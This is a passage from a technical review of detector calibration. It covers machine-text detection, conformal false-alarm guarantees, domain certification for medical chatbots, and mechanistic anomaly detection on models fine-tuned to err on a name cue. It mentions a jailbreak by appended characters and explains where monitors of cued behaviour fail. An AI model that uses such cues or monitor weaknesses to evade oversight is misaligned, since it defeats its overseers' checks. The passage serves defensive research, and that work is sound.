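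Suppose a machine-written recipe is 0.3 standard deviations above average on the Binoculars part and 1.0 above average on the recipe head. Its score is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.58, which exceeds the actual threshold of 0.508. If it were only 0.3 above average on the head, the score would be 0.30 and NormDetect would miss it. The Binoculars part has the larger weight, and the head mainly affects the result in borderline cases.

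Cui and colleagues set a single threshold for the whole site using 3,000 human texts, 375 from each section, so that 0.1% of them, or three texts, could score above it. On 600 machine-written texts, recall rose from 50.5% with cleaned Binoculars to 55.5% with NormDetect, a gain with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 7.2 percentage points. NormDetect caught 36 texts that Binoculars missed, but missed 6 that Binoculars caught. Recall improved in all eight sections. The largest gain was 8 points on Wikipedia, which amounts to six more articles because each section has only 75 machine-written texts.

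The improvement over Binoculars depended on having a separate head for each section. When Cui and colleagues used a single head for all sections at the same weight, recall fell by 11 points, to below what Binoculars achieved without any head. But using the section heads without the Binoculars part gave a recall of only 48.0%. Knowing the genre helped refine a score that already allowed for context, but worked poorly in place of one.

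The same experiments test the ratio more cleanly than RAID does. The average log-likelihood of the cleaned text under one of the two Falcon-7B models that Binoculars uses caught 13.2% of machine texts, while the ratio caught 50.5%. Recall depends heavily on the choice of models. With a newer pair, Gemma-4-12B, it fell to 1.3% for cleaned Binoculars and 14.3% for NormDetect, whose selection procedure gave the Binoculars part no weight. With two other recent pairs, NormDetect's advantage disappeared when both methods flagged the same number of human texts.

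### Checking every section

A detector with a pooled FPR of 0.1% could still have a much higher FPR in poetry, as in the worked example of office text and fiction. Cui and colleagues therefore tested each detector on another 7,521 human texts, 1,000 per section except for reviews, where only 521 remained. For each section they calculated a 95% upper confidence bound on the true FPR. The bound is the FPR at which a detector would have a 5% chance of raising at most as many false alarms as it did in the test. A detector passed if the bound was at most 1% in every section and overall.

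In a section of 1,000 texts, four false alarms give a bound of 0.91% and five give 1.05%, so the limit is four. For the 521 reviews, the limit is one. The table shows how many human texts some of the detectors flagged.

| Detector | Recall | Poetry | Reddit | Recipes | Books | Reviews | Other three | Total | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaned Binoculars | 50.5% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 | Yes |
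| NormDetect | 55.5% | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | Yes |
| AdaDetectGPT | 56.3% | 9 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 16 | No |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 60.3% | 8 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 21 | No |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 82.8% | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 7 | No |
| DivEye | 11.0% | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | No |

Every detector with higher recall than NormDetect had a weakness. Most of Fast-DetectGPT's advantage came from flagging more human texts. It flagged 21, and when Cui and colleagues lowered NormDetect's threshold until it flagged as many, NormDetect's recall was 61.2%, about the same as Fast-DetectGPT's. AdaDetectGPT, a trained variant of Fast-DetectGPT, made more than half its errors on poems. DivEye, which measures how surprise varies through a text, flagged eight recipes but no poems.

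DeBERTa-v3 is a general language model that Cui and colleagues further trained on the same labelled texts as the heads. It caught 50% more machine texts than NormDetect and flagged one fewer human text in total. It failed only because two of its seven false alarms were among the 521 reviews. With the same two false alarms among 628 reviews, its bound would have been just under 1% and it would have passed. The claim that no other detector within the bound matches NormDetect's recall is correct, but it would be false if DeBERTa-v3 had flagged one fewer review.

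The check is strict enough to reject some good detectors by chance. A detector with a true FPR of exactly 0.1% in every section would fail about 12% of the time, mostly because of the reviews. DeBERTa-v3's results still call for caution because it was trained on text from the same generators that wrote the test texts, and Dugan and colleagues found that trained detectors do best on genres and models in their training data. The heads in NormDetect were trained on the same texts as DeBERTa-v3, but they have much less capacity to memorise them.

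Passing also guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%, ten times the 0.1% target. Seven of NormDetect's eight false alarms were poems or Reddit posts, which made up 2,000 of the 7,521 human texts. On Reddit it flagged 0.4% of human posts, four times the target. The section heads reduced missed detections in every genre, but false-alarm rates still differed between genres.

### How many human texts a baseline needs

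Setting a separate threshold for each section could fix this, but 375 calibration texts are too few for an FPR of 0.1%. Even a threshold at their highest score gives an expected FPR of about 0.27%, and reaching 0.1% takes 999 texts. Cui and colleagues had the same problem when they tested a method that sets a conformal threshold (one with a guaranteed error rate) for each range of text lengths. Most ranges had fewer than 999 human texts, so the method never flagged anything in them.

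Proving that a threshold works takes more data than setting it. If the true FPR is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent human texts is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an FPR of p or more with 95% confidence, that chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives 299 texts for p = 1% and 2,995 for p = 0.1%. Covering all eight genres would take 2,392 texts at the 1% level and 23,960 at the 0.1% level, and RAID contains only 14,971 human texts.

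These figures are minimums because they assume no false alarms. One false alarm raises the requirement at the 1% level from 299 to 473 texts, and two raise it to 628. An FPR only slightly below the limit is also hard to demonstrate. A detector with a true FPR of 0.05%, half the stricter limit, has only about a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 2,995 human texts. For rare genres, an operator may have to accept a looser guarantee or have a person review every flagged text.

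Calibrating a detector on too little data can push its false positive rate far above the target. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for finding generated text in collections that developers plan to train on. The tool measures a document's Mahalanobis distance from clean text, using statistics such as the variety of words. For each of six domains, the researchers fitted the reference to 15 documents and first set the threshold on the scores of those same 15. With a target of 5%, the tool flagged 21.1% of clean encyclopaedic, legal and clinical documents, 10.0% of general web prose and no news. Lowering the target to 1% hardly changed the rates for the three worst domains.

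Having only 15 scores explains part of this, because a new document would exceed the highest of them about 6% of the time even in ideal conditions. The rest probably comes from setting the threshold on the same documents used to fit the reference. When Myakala and colleagues instead set it on 100 separate documents per domain, without changing the features or the fitted reference, all six rates lay between 4.4% and 6.7%. The rate for news rose from zero to 5.6%.

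The comparison is useful mainly as a demonstration of the method. All the documents except source code came from templates, so the 21% is weak evidence about real contracts or medical notes. Each domain also had only 90 test results. Four false alarms give a rate of 4.4%, but the upper bound, calculated as for the web sections, is about 10%.

### Genres missing from the training data

In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Kirichenko (2026) tested a detector on kinds of text missing from its training data. The Russian-language collection has 803 human documents and 1,079 from four families of language models. Kirichenko trained a classifier on 22 features of style and repeated the test 18 times, each time withholding a different group of texts from training. The median false positive rate was 3.8%, but it reached 31.0% when the withheld genre was SEO writing (articles designed to rank well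 in web searches).

That 31% covers all the human texts in the test. The rate was 38% for SEO articles and 52% for scientific papers. Scientific papers were in the test set all 18 times, and their median false positive rate was only 6.6%. Leaving one genre out of training therefore raised the false positive rate even more for another genre. A site that tests a new detector only on its newest section could miss this.

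The classifier's settings also contributed. Kirichenko had corrected a flaw in the method for choosing how strongly to limit the classifier's complexity, and the correction alone raised the FPR for that split by 23 percentage points. The earlier method had happened to give a setting that worked better on the withheld genre, but nobody could have known that without the test results, which an operator facing a new genre would not have.

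Another of Kirichenko's tests shows that a high AUROC doesn't rule out false accusations. The test used a classifier that received only the name of the platform each text came from. Its median AUROC was 1.0, a perfect ranking, because human and machine texts in the collection came from different places. But at the fixed threshold of 0.5, it classified every human text from an unfamiliar platform as machine-written, giving a median FPR of 100%.

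Formatting also affected the verdicts, as it may have with the numbered recipes. Removing the bold markers from one machine-written document changed none of its words, but it changed which lines the software treated as headings. All six versions of the classifier that could be tested on the document then switched from confidently labeling it machine-written to labeling it human-written.

Kirichenko also compared texts that the same model wrote on the same subject under different instructions. One prompt was neutral, and another told the model to avoid typical features of machine writing. Text from the second prompt scored as more human on three measures, including the average surprise of its tokens. The fourth measure, a language model acting as a judge, rated it as slightly more machine-like. The prompt therefore changes the score even when the model stays the same, and the direction of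 the change depends on the detector. Using a separate baseline for each genre would not remove this variation.

### Non-native writers

Detectors' error rates can also differ between groups of writers. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors flagged more than half of these essays as machine-written, but they rarely flagged essays by American schoolchildren. This is probably because people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words and constructions, which lowers perplexity.

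Later evidence is mixed. Dugan and colleagues say their results support the finding, and they oppose any use of detectors to punish people. But the support is indirect, because they report false positive rates by genre and not separately for non-native writers. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars was about equally accurate on non-native writers' essays before and after the grammar was corrected. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, built their own detectors for essays from the GRE, a graduate admissions exam, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

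These results can all be right, because the detectors differed. Those of 2023 were mostly general tools, and several relied on perplexity with no correction for context. The GRE detectors were trained on a large sample of the same kind of essay they would later classify, including many by non-native speakers. The bias therefore seems to depend on the score a detector uses and on its reference data, so a finding about one detector may not apply to another.

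Sample size also limits what the reassuring results can prove. Ninety-one essays are enough to reveal an error rate above 50%, but if a new detector flagged none of them, the upper bound on its FPR would still be 3.2%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 texts with none flagged, as in any genre.

A website can handle recipes separately because it knows which section a post came from, but it usually can't do the same for non-native writers because it doesn't know their first language. Asking for it or guessing it from the text would raise other problems. Without that information, the limit from *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* applies. If a group's writing resembles machine text on everything the detector measures, the operator can falsely flag fewer of that group's texts only by catching fewer machine texts.

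## Medical and other specialised models: keeping answers within a domain

A specialised chatbot, unlike a general one, is allowed to answer in only one domain, so the operator wants to flag everything else, including good answers on other subjects. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, give the example of a health chatbot that refuses to help with tax fraud, then supplies a five-point plan when the user adds a string of odd characters to the request.

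Harmless questions can also cause problems when they fall outside a model's speciality. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) asked two specialised models general medical questions. MentaLLaMA, built for mental-health analysis, related most of its answers to mental health, while EYE-LLaMA, built for ophthalmology, mostly hallucinated.

### A p-value from 199 ordinary questions

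Conformal anomaly detection can turn any anomaly score into a p-value. The operator scores a calibration set of n normal examples, then compares each new item with them:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose the operator of a medical chatbot has 199 ordinary medical questions for calibration. If five of them score at least as high as a new question, the new question's p-value is 6/200, or 0.03. With a threshold of 0.01, the detector flags a new question only if at most one calibration question scores at least as high.

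The false positive rate is then at most 1% if the normal questions are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. A new normal question is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the ranking, so it has a 2 in 200 chance of being in the top two. Ties can only lower this chance. The bound holds whatever the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score, but it does not guarantee any level of recall, since even random scores would satisfy it.

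Exchangeability fails if the calibration questions come from textbooks and the real questions come from patients. *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, notes that researchers have extended these p-values to some shifts of this kind.

The 1% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average may not satisfy an operator who has only one set. With 199 calibration questions, about 41% of operators would have a true FPR above 1%, and about 9% would have one above 2%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of operators, such as 95%, though these sometimes reduce recall. A simple version is to flag only scores above the highest of 299 calibration scores. By the same arithmetic as for human web texts, this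 gives 95% confidence that the FPR is at most 1%.

A low FPR can still leave most flags wrong. If 20 of 10,000 daily questions are off-topic and the detector catches them all, a 1% FPR adds about 100 false alarms, so about five in six flags are wrong. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false flags. With a limit of q, it can flag the k most suspicious of m items only if the k-th smallest p-value is at most kq/m. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds for conformal p-values, on average over calibration sets. But 199 calibration questions cannot give a p-value below 0.005, so with q = 10% the procedure would flag nothing unless at least 500 of the 10,000 questions reached that minimum. Flagging only 20 would require at least 4,999 calibration questions.

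Combining p-values to test a whole batch needs more care, because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set. If that set contains few high scores by chance, every new item looks more unusual. Bates and colleagues show that Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, has a false-alarm rate of about 20.5% instead of 5% when the batch is three times the size of a large calibration set.

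### Switching off neurons

Gupta and colleagues use conformal p-values with a score based on how easily a model's answer changes under dropout, which switches off some of a neural network's neurons. They define a layer's dropout tolerance as the smallest fraction of its neurons that must be off before the answer changes. They hypothesise that a specialised model spreads what it has learned about its own domain across more neurons, so its answers there should tolerate more dropout.

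To measure tolerance, the detector records the model's normal answer and finds the 30 most active neurons in one layer when the model produces the last token. It switches off five of these neurons, then ten, and so on, generating the answer again each time. A version of GPT-4o judges whether the meaning of each new answer has changed. The anomaly score is one minus the tolerance. If a layer has 4,000 neurons and the answer changes after ten are off, the tolerance is 0.25% and the score is 0.9975.

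The detector repeats this in layers 7, 15 and 22, computes a p-value for each, and doubles their average. Doubling keeps the false-alarm guarantee valid even though the layers' results are related. For example, p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 average 0.03, so the combined value is 0.06 and the detector would not flag the question at a 5% threshold.

Gupta and colleagues tested both medical models on questions about COVID-19 research and on Indian medical entrance exams, with eye questions removed for EYE-LLaMA. These are the AUROCs:

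| Method | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-19 | EYE-LLaMA, exams | MentaLLaMA, COVID-19 | MentaLLaMA, exams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| P-value, layer 7 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Majority vote of three layers | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Combined p-value, three layers | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gains as "2% to 37%", but these are percentage points. The smallest gain is from 0.94 to 0.96 and the largest is from 0.54 to 0.91. Combining the layers added 6 and 8 points for EYE-LLaMA and 2 points in each test of MentaLLaMA, compared with using the p-value from layer 7 alone.

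The 37-point gain is hard to interpret. A p-value from one layer is only a score's rank among the calibration scores, so it should put questions in nearly the same order as the raw score and have nearly the same AUROC. The jump from 0.54 to 0.83 in layer 7 must have another cause, perhaps the treatment of answers that never changed. All the baselines also use dropout, so the results don't show whether the method is better than a simpler score such as perplexity.

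The format of the questions may account for some of the success. Multiple-choice answers changed more easily than written ones. Multiple-choice questions made up about 41% of those whose answers changed within ten neurons, but only 10% of those that needed more than 30. The entrance exams are entirely multiple-choice, and both models had higher AUROCs on them than on the COVID-19 questions, so the detector may partly be recognising a format, as with the numbered recipes.

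The score is also coarse. With steps of five neurons and a limit of 30, it takes only about six values per layer, so many questions get the same score. If a fifth of the calibration questions change at the first step, no question can have a p-value below 0.2 in that layer. A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still flag nothing at a 1% or 5% threshold.

Some answers do not change even when all 30 neurons are turned off. In layer 22 of EYE-LLaMA, this happened for about 44% of calibration questions. The detector leaves a layer out of the average for any question where this happens. If no layer gives a p-value, as happened for 3% of questions, the detector treats the question as normal. The theorem on combining p-values does not cover leaving some out based on the result. Giving unchanged answers the lowest possible anomaly score would avoid this problem.

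EYE-LLaMA's false-alarm rate stayed within the limit the check is meant to guarantee at every threshold tested, from 0 to 0.5. MentaLLaMA's exceeded it at some of the higher thresholds, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to unrepresentative calibration data. The check can also be slow, since it may need more than a dozen extra answers to each question.

### A limit on each forbidden answer

Polysemantic Dropout scores the input, using the model's answers only to decide whether the question belongs to the domain. VALID, a method from Emde and colleagues, scores the output instead.

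VALID needs a capable general model, L, and a small guide model, G, trained from scratch only on text from the allowed domain. L writes a response y to the prompt x. The system then compares the response's probability under L with its probability under G, which does not receive the prompt. It returns the response if

log₂ [ L(y | x) / G(y) ] ≤ k · N,

where N is the number of tokens and k is the threshold. Otherwise it asks L for another response, and after T failed attempts it abstains. The score is a likelihood ratio like the one for genomes, with the general model as the background.

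The acceptance rule also limits how likely any particular response can be. With one attempt, the system returns y no more often than L proposes it, and only when L(y | x) is at most 2^(kN) · G(y). Allowing T attempts multiplies the limit by T, so the complete system M satisfies

M(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) · T · G(y).

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no prompt, even an adversarial one, can raise the probability of that response above the limit.

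Emde and colleagues illustrate the ratio with a general model that gives every token a probability of 0.1. The guide gives each token a probability of 0.05 in an allowed response and 0.01 in an off-domain one. The base-2 log ratio per token is 1 for the allowed response and about 3.3 for the off-domain one, so a threshold of k = 2 separates them. For an off-domain response of ten tokens, the upper limit on its probability with one attempt is 2²⁰ × 0.01¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁴. The general model alone would produce it with probability 10⁻¹⁰.

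Emde and colleagues call this a domain certificate when the same limit, ε, holds for every forbidden response. They suggest that a system handling ten requests a second needs an ε of about 10⁻⁹ if the operator can tolerate one forbidden response a year. But the limit applies to each exact wording separately, not to their combined probability. A ten-token answer with two interchangeable choices for each token has 1,024 wordings. If each has a probability of 10⁻⁹ on every request, the system would produce one of them about 320 times a year. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that adding up the limits over all forbidden responses is impractical.

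The difficulty is clearer in long responses, because any exact sequence of 100 tokens is improbable. Suppose a response has 90 medical tokens and 10 about tax fraud, with the same probabilities as above. Its average log ratio is about 1.2, so the system accepts it, even though its certified limit is about 10⁻⁷⁷. A small limit therefore doesn't mean the filter blocks that kind of answer.

Comparing the limit with the general model's own probability is therefore more informative. Emde and colleagues did this for medical questions, using Llama-3-8B as the general model and a 184-million-parameter guide. When k was set to reject 10% of medical answers, the limit for the median off-domain answer was about 24 orders of magnitude below the general model's probability. VALID rejected 99% of off-domain answers and 1% of medical ones at the threshold that best separated the two groups.

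Certification requires rejecting more medical answers than detection alone. The worst response in the finite sample of forbidden responses available determines ε. Reaching an ε of 10⁻⁵ meant rejecting about 15% of medical answers. The general model correctly answered 73.4% of the biomedical research questions in PubMedQA. Counting only correct answers that VALID would also accept, the score was 66.7% at an ε of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰.

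Because the guide never receives the prompt, it can't detect an answer that is wrong only in context. Emde and colleagues give the example of a tax chatbot that replies "Once a year." This is a reasonable answer to a question about filing a tax return but bad advice on how often to shower. A detector that scores the question could catch this case, but it would miss an off-topic answer to a medical question. Emde and colleagues suggest training the general model to repeat the subject of the question in its answer, so that the subject is in the text the guide checks.

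### Guides with broader knowledge

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models*, argue that a guide trained from scratch on one domain has too little language ability. Their method, PRISM, starts with Llama-3.2-1B, a small general model. Without further training, this model is useless as a guide because it assigns high likelihood to text on any subject. PRISM therefore trains it on about 20,000 medical answers and a similar number of answers on other subjects.

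Zhang and colleagues tried four training objectives. The two most successful were PRISM-GA, which raises the likelihood of medical answers and lowers that of other answers, and PRISM-BC, which turns the guide into a classifier. The first three result columns below are for answers that Llama-3-8B wrote. The last two give accuracy on PubMedQA with certification, compared with 72.5% for the unrestricted model.

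| Guide | Medical answers flagged | Off-domain answers flagged | AUROC | Accuracy at ε = 10⁻⁵ | Accuracy at ε = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VALID, 200,000 training examples | 9.4% | 90.5% | 0.959 | 31.8% | 0.4% |
| PRISM-GA | 3.1% | 97.6% | 0.993 | 65.5% | 45.1% |
| PRISM-BC | 8.6% | 98.5% | 0.983 | 72.4% | 72.4% |

PRISM-BC also outperformed VALID on two collections of real chatbot conversations that were not used in training, with AUROCs of 0.999 and 0.998, compared with 0.970 and 0.993 for VALID.

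VALID's certified accuracy here is far below the 66.7% and 47.7% that Emde and colleagues reported, although Zhang and colleagues used the published guide. A likely reason is that they used a different sample of forbidden answers. How convincing a certificate is depends on this sample, because the worst answer in it determines ε. Adding even one answer to which the guide assigns a high probability forces a stricter threshold.

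PRISM-BC's accuracy of 72.4% probably overstates its performance in use. The certified test checks whether the guide accepts the dataset's own correct answers. PRISM-BC flagged 0.1% of medical answers from the dataset but 8.6% of those that Llama wrote. Some of its off-domain training examples came from Llama models, so it may have partly learned to associate Llama's style with off-domain subjects.

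The same confusion may have helped PRISM-BC on another test, in which Llama wrote convincing explanations for false medical answers. It separated these from genuine answers with an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.801 for VALID and 0.841 for the untrained guide.

Using a classifier also changes what the certificate means, although the formula still holds because its proof uses only the acceptance rule. A language model's probabilities must add up to 1 across all responses, which limits how many responses can have high probability. A classifier's scores have no such limit, so it could give high scores to every response on a subject absent from its training data.

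Zhang and colleagues also tested 100 mathematics questions written as medical stories, some about calculating doses. PRISM-BC flagged all 100 and no ordinary medical answers. VALID flagged 86, along with 17.1% of ordinary medical answers. PRISM-BC is clearly better if all mathematics is off-topic, but a nurse might reasonably expect a medical chatbot to calculate a dose. The benchmark labels these questions as anomalies because they don't resemble PubMedQA, though they could equally be legitimate novelty.

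### Rare specialties

As with the pooled threshold for office text and fiction, a valid FPR of 1% is only an average over the mix of normal questions. If 1% of those questions come from one specialty, the detector could flag all of them and no other normal questions, and still meet that rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

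Barber and colleagues study prediction sets, which are ranges meant to contain the true outcome with a given probability. Their results apply to detectors if we treat the prediction set as the range of outputs that the detector would not flag for a given input. A 95% chance that the set contains a normal output then means a 5% false positive rate.

When the groups are known, the standard remedy is to calibrate each one separately, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. For example, the detector compares a new eye question only with calibration questions about eyes, so the guarantee holds within that specialty. With a 1% threshold, each group needs at least 99 calibration questions, or the detector never flags anything in it.

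Operators can't avoid defining groups simply by seeking a guarantee for every individual input. Barber and colleagues explain why such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data. If inputs vary continuously, the calibration set almost never contains the exact input in question. Similar inputs don't help, because normal outputs might be completely different at that one point unless we assume smoothness. Any prediction interval that allows for this must have infinite expected length almost everywhere. A detector with the same guarantee would have to flag almost nothing, or flag at random.

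Protecting every group above a certain size, without specifying the groups, is nearly as hard. The crude way to guarantee an FPR of at most 1% in any group that makes up at least 5% of inputs is to set the overall FPR to 0.05% (5% of 1%). In the office-text example, this would reduce recall from 57% to 21%. Barber and colleagues prove that, for prediction intervals, no method can do substantially better than this.

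### Groups that overlap

*Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) offers a compromise in which the operator lists the groups that matter and the method controls the error rate in each. The groups may overlap, so a question about a child's eyesight can belong to both "children" and "eyes", which separate calibration does not allow.

The method gives each group a number, and the threshold for an input is the sum of the numbers for all the groups it belongs to. If "eyes" contributes 2.0 and "children" 0.4, the threshold for a question about a child's eyes is 2.4. Quantile regression, which estimates a chosen percentile instead of an average, sets the numbers so that about the intended share of scores in every group is above the threshold. The fit includes the new item along with the calibration items and treats them all alike, so the exchangeability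 argument still holds.

Translated into false alarms, the FPR in each group G is at most the target α. If the scores are continuous, it is also at least

α − (number of groups) / [ (n + 1) · P(G) ],

where P(G) is the group's share of inputs. With ten groups, 1,999 calibration questions and a specialty that supplies 5% of inputs, the subtracted term is 0.1. At a 5% target, the specialty's FPR could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 5%, and if it is near 0, recall may also be poor. With 19,999 calibration questions the range narrows to between 4% and 5%. A randomised version of the method achieves the target exactly, whatever the sample size.

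The guarantee also holds under some changes in the mix of inputs. For example, if the share of children's questions doubles, the FPR stays within the limit as long as normal scores for each kind of question stay the same. For broader ranges of changes, an exact guarantee is again impossible, but Gibbs and colleagues can estimate how far the error rate will be from the target.

If the operator lists only "children" and "eyes" as groups, questions about children's eyes could still have a high FPR, because the method controls only the average FPR in each listed group. The operator would have to list the combination as a third group. For EYE-LLaMA, multiple-choice questions would be another sensible group. Their answers change easily under dropout, so Polysemantic Dropout probably flags normal multiple-choice eye questions more often than ones with written answers. Gupta and colleagues reported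 the FPR only for all normal questions together.

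## Models trained to behave differently on cue: harmless novelty against changed behaviour

Calibrating each group separately works only for kinds of question the operator has already collected. A deployed model also receives questions unlike any in the reference set, and the operator needs to know whether the model is responding normally to unfamiliar material or has started to behave differently. Researchers can rarely test this with ordinary data, because nobody knows which outputs came from changed behaviour. Some therefore train models to change their behaviour on a known cue.

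In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to make a systematic error when it names Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob's error is to increase the first digit of the sum by one, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36 and rejects 26. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models.

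They used these models partly to test mechanistic anomaly detection, which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, outlined in 2022. This approach looks for signs inside the network that an output came from an unusual process, even if the output looks ordinary. The quirky models suit this test because "True" looks the same whether it comes from correct arithmetic or from Bob's rule.

### Alice's hard questions as the normal class

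A question's difficulty increases with the smaller of its two numbers. The detector's reference contains only Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each set. The test questions come from the hardest quarter, and the detector has to separate Bob's from Alice's.

All the test questions are therefore unfamiliar to the detector, but only Bob's involve changed behaviour, so Alice's hard questions are legitimate novelty. If the normal class in the test were Alice's easy questions, a detector that responded only to large numbers could get a perfect AUROC. With her hard questions as the normal class, it would get about 0.5, because her numbers are as large as Bob's.

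A good AUROC on this test can still leave the operator without a usable threshold. Suppose Alice's easy and hard questions score like the office text and fiction in the earlier example, at N(0,1) and N(2,1), and Bob's hard questions follow N(3.5,1). The AUROC for separating Bob's hard questions from Alice's is 0.86. But the operator can calibrate only on easy questions, and a threshold that flags 1% of those also flags 37% of Alice's hard ones, as the office threshold did with fiction. A threshold that flags 1% of Alice's hard questions catches only 20% of Bob's.

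Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason. Their paper and later work on these models at EleutherAI, the research group where Mallen worked, both report AUROC, so the results don't include false-alarm rates.

### The 2023 results

The 2023 detector used probes, which are simple classifiers that take a network's hidden states as input. Mallen and colleagues trained one probe per layer to recognise true statements. They then fitted a Gaussian to the probes' joint outputs on Alice's easy questions and scored new questions by their Mahalanobis distance from it.

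The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe, and most tasks scored close to 1. The weakest results, from 0.69 to 0.90, were on capital cities, school science and book authors, where the models' behaviour differed little between Alice and Bob.

One plausible reason for the success is that probes on different layers can give different answers when the model answers as Bob. Probes on the middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead. Such differences would be rare on Alice's questions.

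But a detector could succeed just by noticing an unfamiliar name, because every normal question contained "Alice" and every anomalous one contained "Bob", which was missing from the reference. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (April 2025), David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose prevented this by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The reference contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test used twelve other names from each group.

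They ran the same detector on Mistral 7B with the old and new names. On every task except modular addition (arithmetic with remainders), detection was no better with the new names, and often much worse. The detector had therefore probably been relying partly on the names.

### Measuring oddness inside the network

Johnston and colleagues compared many detectors on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Most used activations, the numbers a network's layers compute as it processes a text. Others used attribution, which estimates how much each part of the network affects the choice between "Yes" and "No". They estimated this effect as the shift in the answer if the part's activation were replaced with its average. A part that matters for Bob's answers but not for Alice's could then reveal the change in behaviour.

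They scored activations by Mahalanobis distance and by the local outlier factor, which compares the density of reference examples around an item with the density around that item's neighbours. If a new question is about 6 units from its nearest references, and those references are about 2 units from their own neighbours, its factor is roughly 3, whereas a typical item's is near 1. Unlike a single Gaussian, the local outlier factor can handle reference data with several clusters.

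Another score counted the features that were active on a new question but never on the reference. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large collection. This count alone can't separate novelty from changed behaviour, since a hard question from Alice may also activate new features.

They also tried a normalizing flow, a reversible model from the same family as Glow. It had learned to turn the activations of the original Llama model into a simple, known distribution. These are the average AUROCs for some of the detectors:

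| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Unseen autoencoder features | not tested | 0.737 |
| Flow, Mahalanobis distance | not tested | 0.737 |
| Flow, its own density | not tested | 0.581 |

The flow's density did little better than chance. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, an informal account of the same experiments, suggests that fine-tuning or the style of the prompts had moved the activations away from those the flow had learned. Fitting a mean and covariance to the flow's output for Alice's easy questions raised the average to 0.737, about the level of the plain Mahalanobis distance. The flow's density therefore seems to have failed because it used the wrong reference.

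The more elaborate scores mostly made the same distinctions as Mahalanobis distance. Across tasks and layers, its AUROCs had a correlation of 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and 0.99 with those for unseen autoencoder features, so an operator would gain little by running all three. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations did not improve the results.

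Scoring a whole batch together worked better than scoring items one at a time, as EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* had already reported. The best method, called quantum entropy, rescales the test activations so that the reference varies equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the test batch varies most. Its score combines an item's overall distance from the reference with its distance along that direction. The average AUROC was 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama.

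Batches may help because difficulty moves all the test questions in roughly the same direction, which adds little to their spread, while a mixture of Alice's and Bob's behaviour splits the questions into two clusters. If so, batches would help less when changed behaviour is rare. Bob's questions were not rare in this test, but an operator might be looking for one such output in thousands.

### Where detection failed

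Detection failed only on tasks outside arithmetic. The table below shows AUROCs for the original detector with one common type of probe in the 2023 column, and for the local outlier factor with the new names in the other two. The columns differ in features and models as well as names, so the drop from 2023 has more than one cause.

| Task | Bob's rule | 2023 | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
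| Check an addition | Adds one to the sum's first digit | 0.94 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Does a city have over 30,000 people? | Yes, if it is in one of the ten most populous countries | not tested | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Is a city in the northern hemisphere? | Yes, if it is east of Greenwich | 0.997 | 0.846 | 0.583 |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Looks for words such as "not" | 0.993 | 0.513 | 0.558 |
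| Is a science answer right? | Yes, if it appears in the accompanying passage | 0.83 | 0.619 | 0.572 |
| Is a review positive? | Yes, if it contains a word from a list of positive words | 0.999 | 0.658 | 0.488 |

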